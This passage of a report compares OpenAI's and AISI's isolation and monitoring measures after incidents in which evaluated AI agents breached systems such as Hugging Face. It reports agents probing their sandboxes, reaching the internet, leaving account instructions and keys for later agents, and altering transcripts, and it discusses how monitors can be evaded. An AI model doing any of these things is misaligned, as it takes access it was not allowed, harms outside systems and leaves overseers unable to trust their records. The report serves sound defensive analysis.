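| OpenAI | Connections only to approved destinations; risky code only inside virtual machines; two separate layers of network isolation; stricter limits on shared servers, or their replacement | Automated review of agents' written reasoning and actions; more sensors on individual machines; tripwires; staff on call at all hours |
| AISI | Detailed network controls in its simulated networks; internet access only where someone has justified it | A monitor that watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope |

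AISI also promised to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work still to do.

The two columns depend on different assumptions. A network control that refuses every connection except those on a short list still works if the agent knows the list, so it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement. It can still contain a flaw, as the shared server did, which is why OpenAI now wants independent layers. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions needs more favourable conditions, because the agent must not be able to disable it or falsify what it reads, and someone must respond before the damage is done. Isolation makes these conditions more likely to hold, so monitoring cannot replace it.

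OpenAI relies heavily on isolation to contain agents while staff respond to an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. During the July incident, agents posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

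OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident for a month, and the agents had written very openly about what they were doing. By the academic rule, OpenAI's claim is a result against an old attack. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (November 2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how the testers had prepared their attacks.

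### What a developer can do with an agent but not with a person

Developers have some advantages over an agent that no defender has over a human attacker. They own the agent's environment, so they decide what it can reach, how many copies run and when to stop them. For example, on 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack.

AI developers can also inspect a model's reasoning, internal activity and past transcripts. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from millions of past runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run and were sometimes rewarded for it. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's new monitoring also examines a model's internal activity at every token. Anthropic scanned its past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.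 Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finally, developers can repeat an evaluation and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a human attacker. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

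Repeating a test works best for detecting common misbehaviour. If agents misbehave in 8% of runs, as they did in AISI's evaluation, 50 independent runs have about a 99% chance of showing the problem. If they misbehave in one run out of 10,000, the chance is only 0.5%. The runs may also not be independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages and instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents in a later run recovered keys that others had left behind. A developer who wants independent runs has to remove such traces first.

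The records can also be less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small alterations in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the team received. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different records, but an investigator needs to know which logs an agent could influence before relying on them.

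Containing a dangerous model can also prevent researchers from studying it. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents running on the main model behind the attack had written in July, but they could not query the model to test what those agents would have done under different conditions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either.
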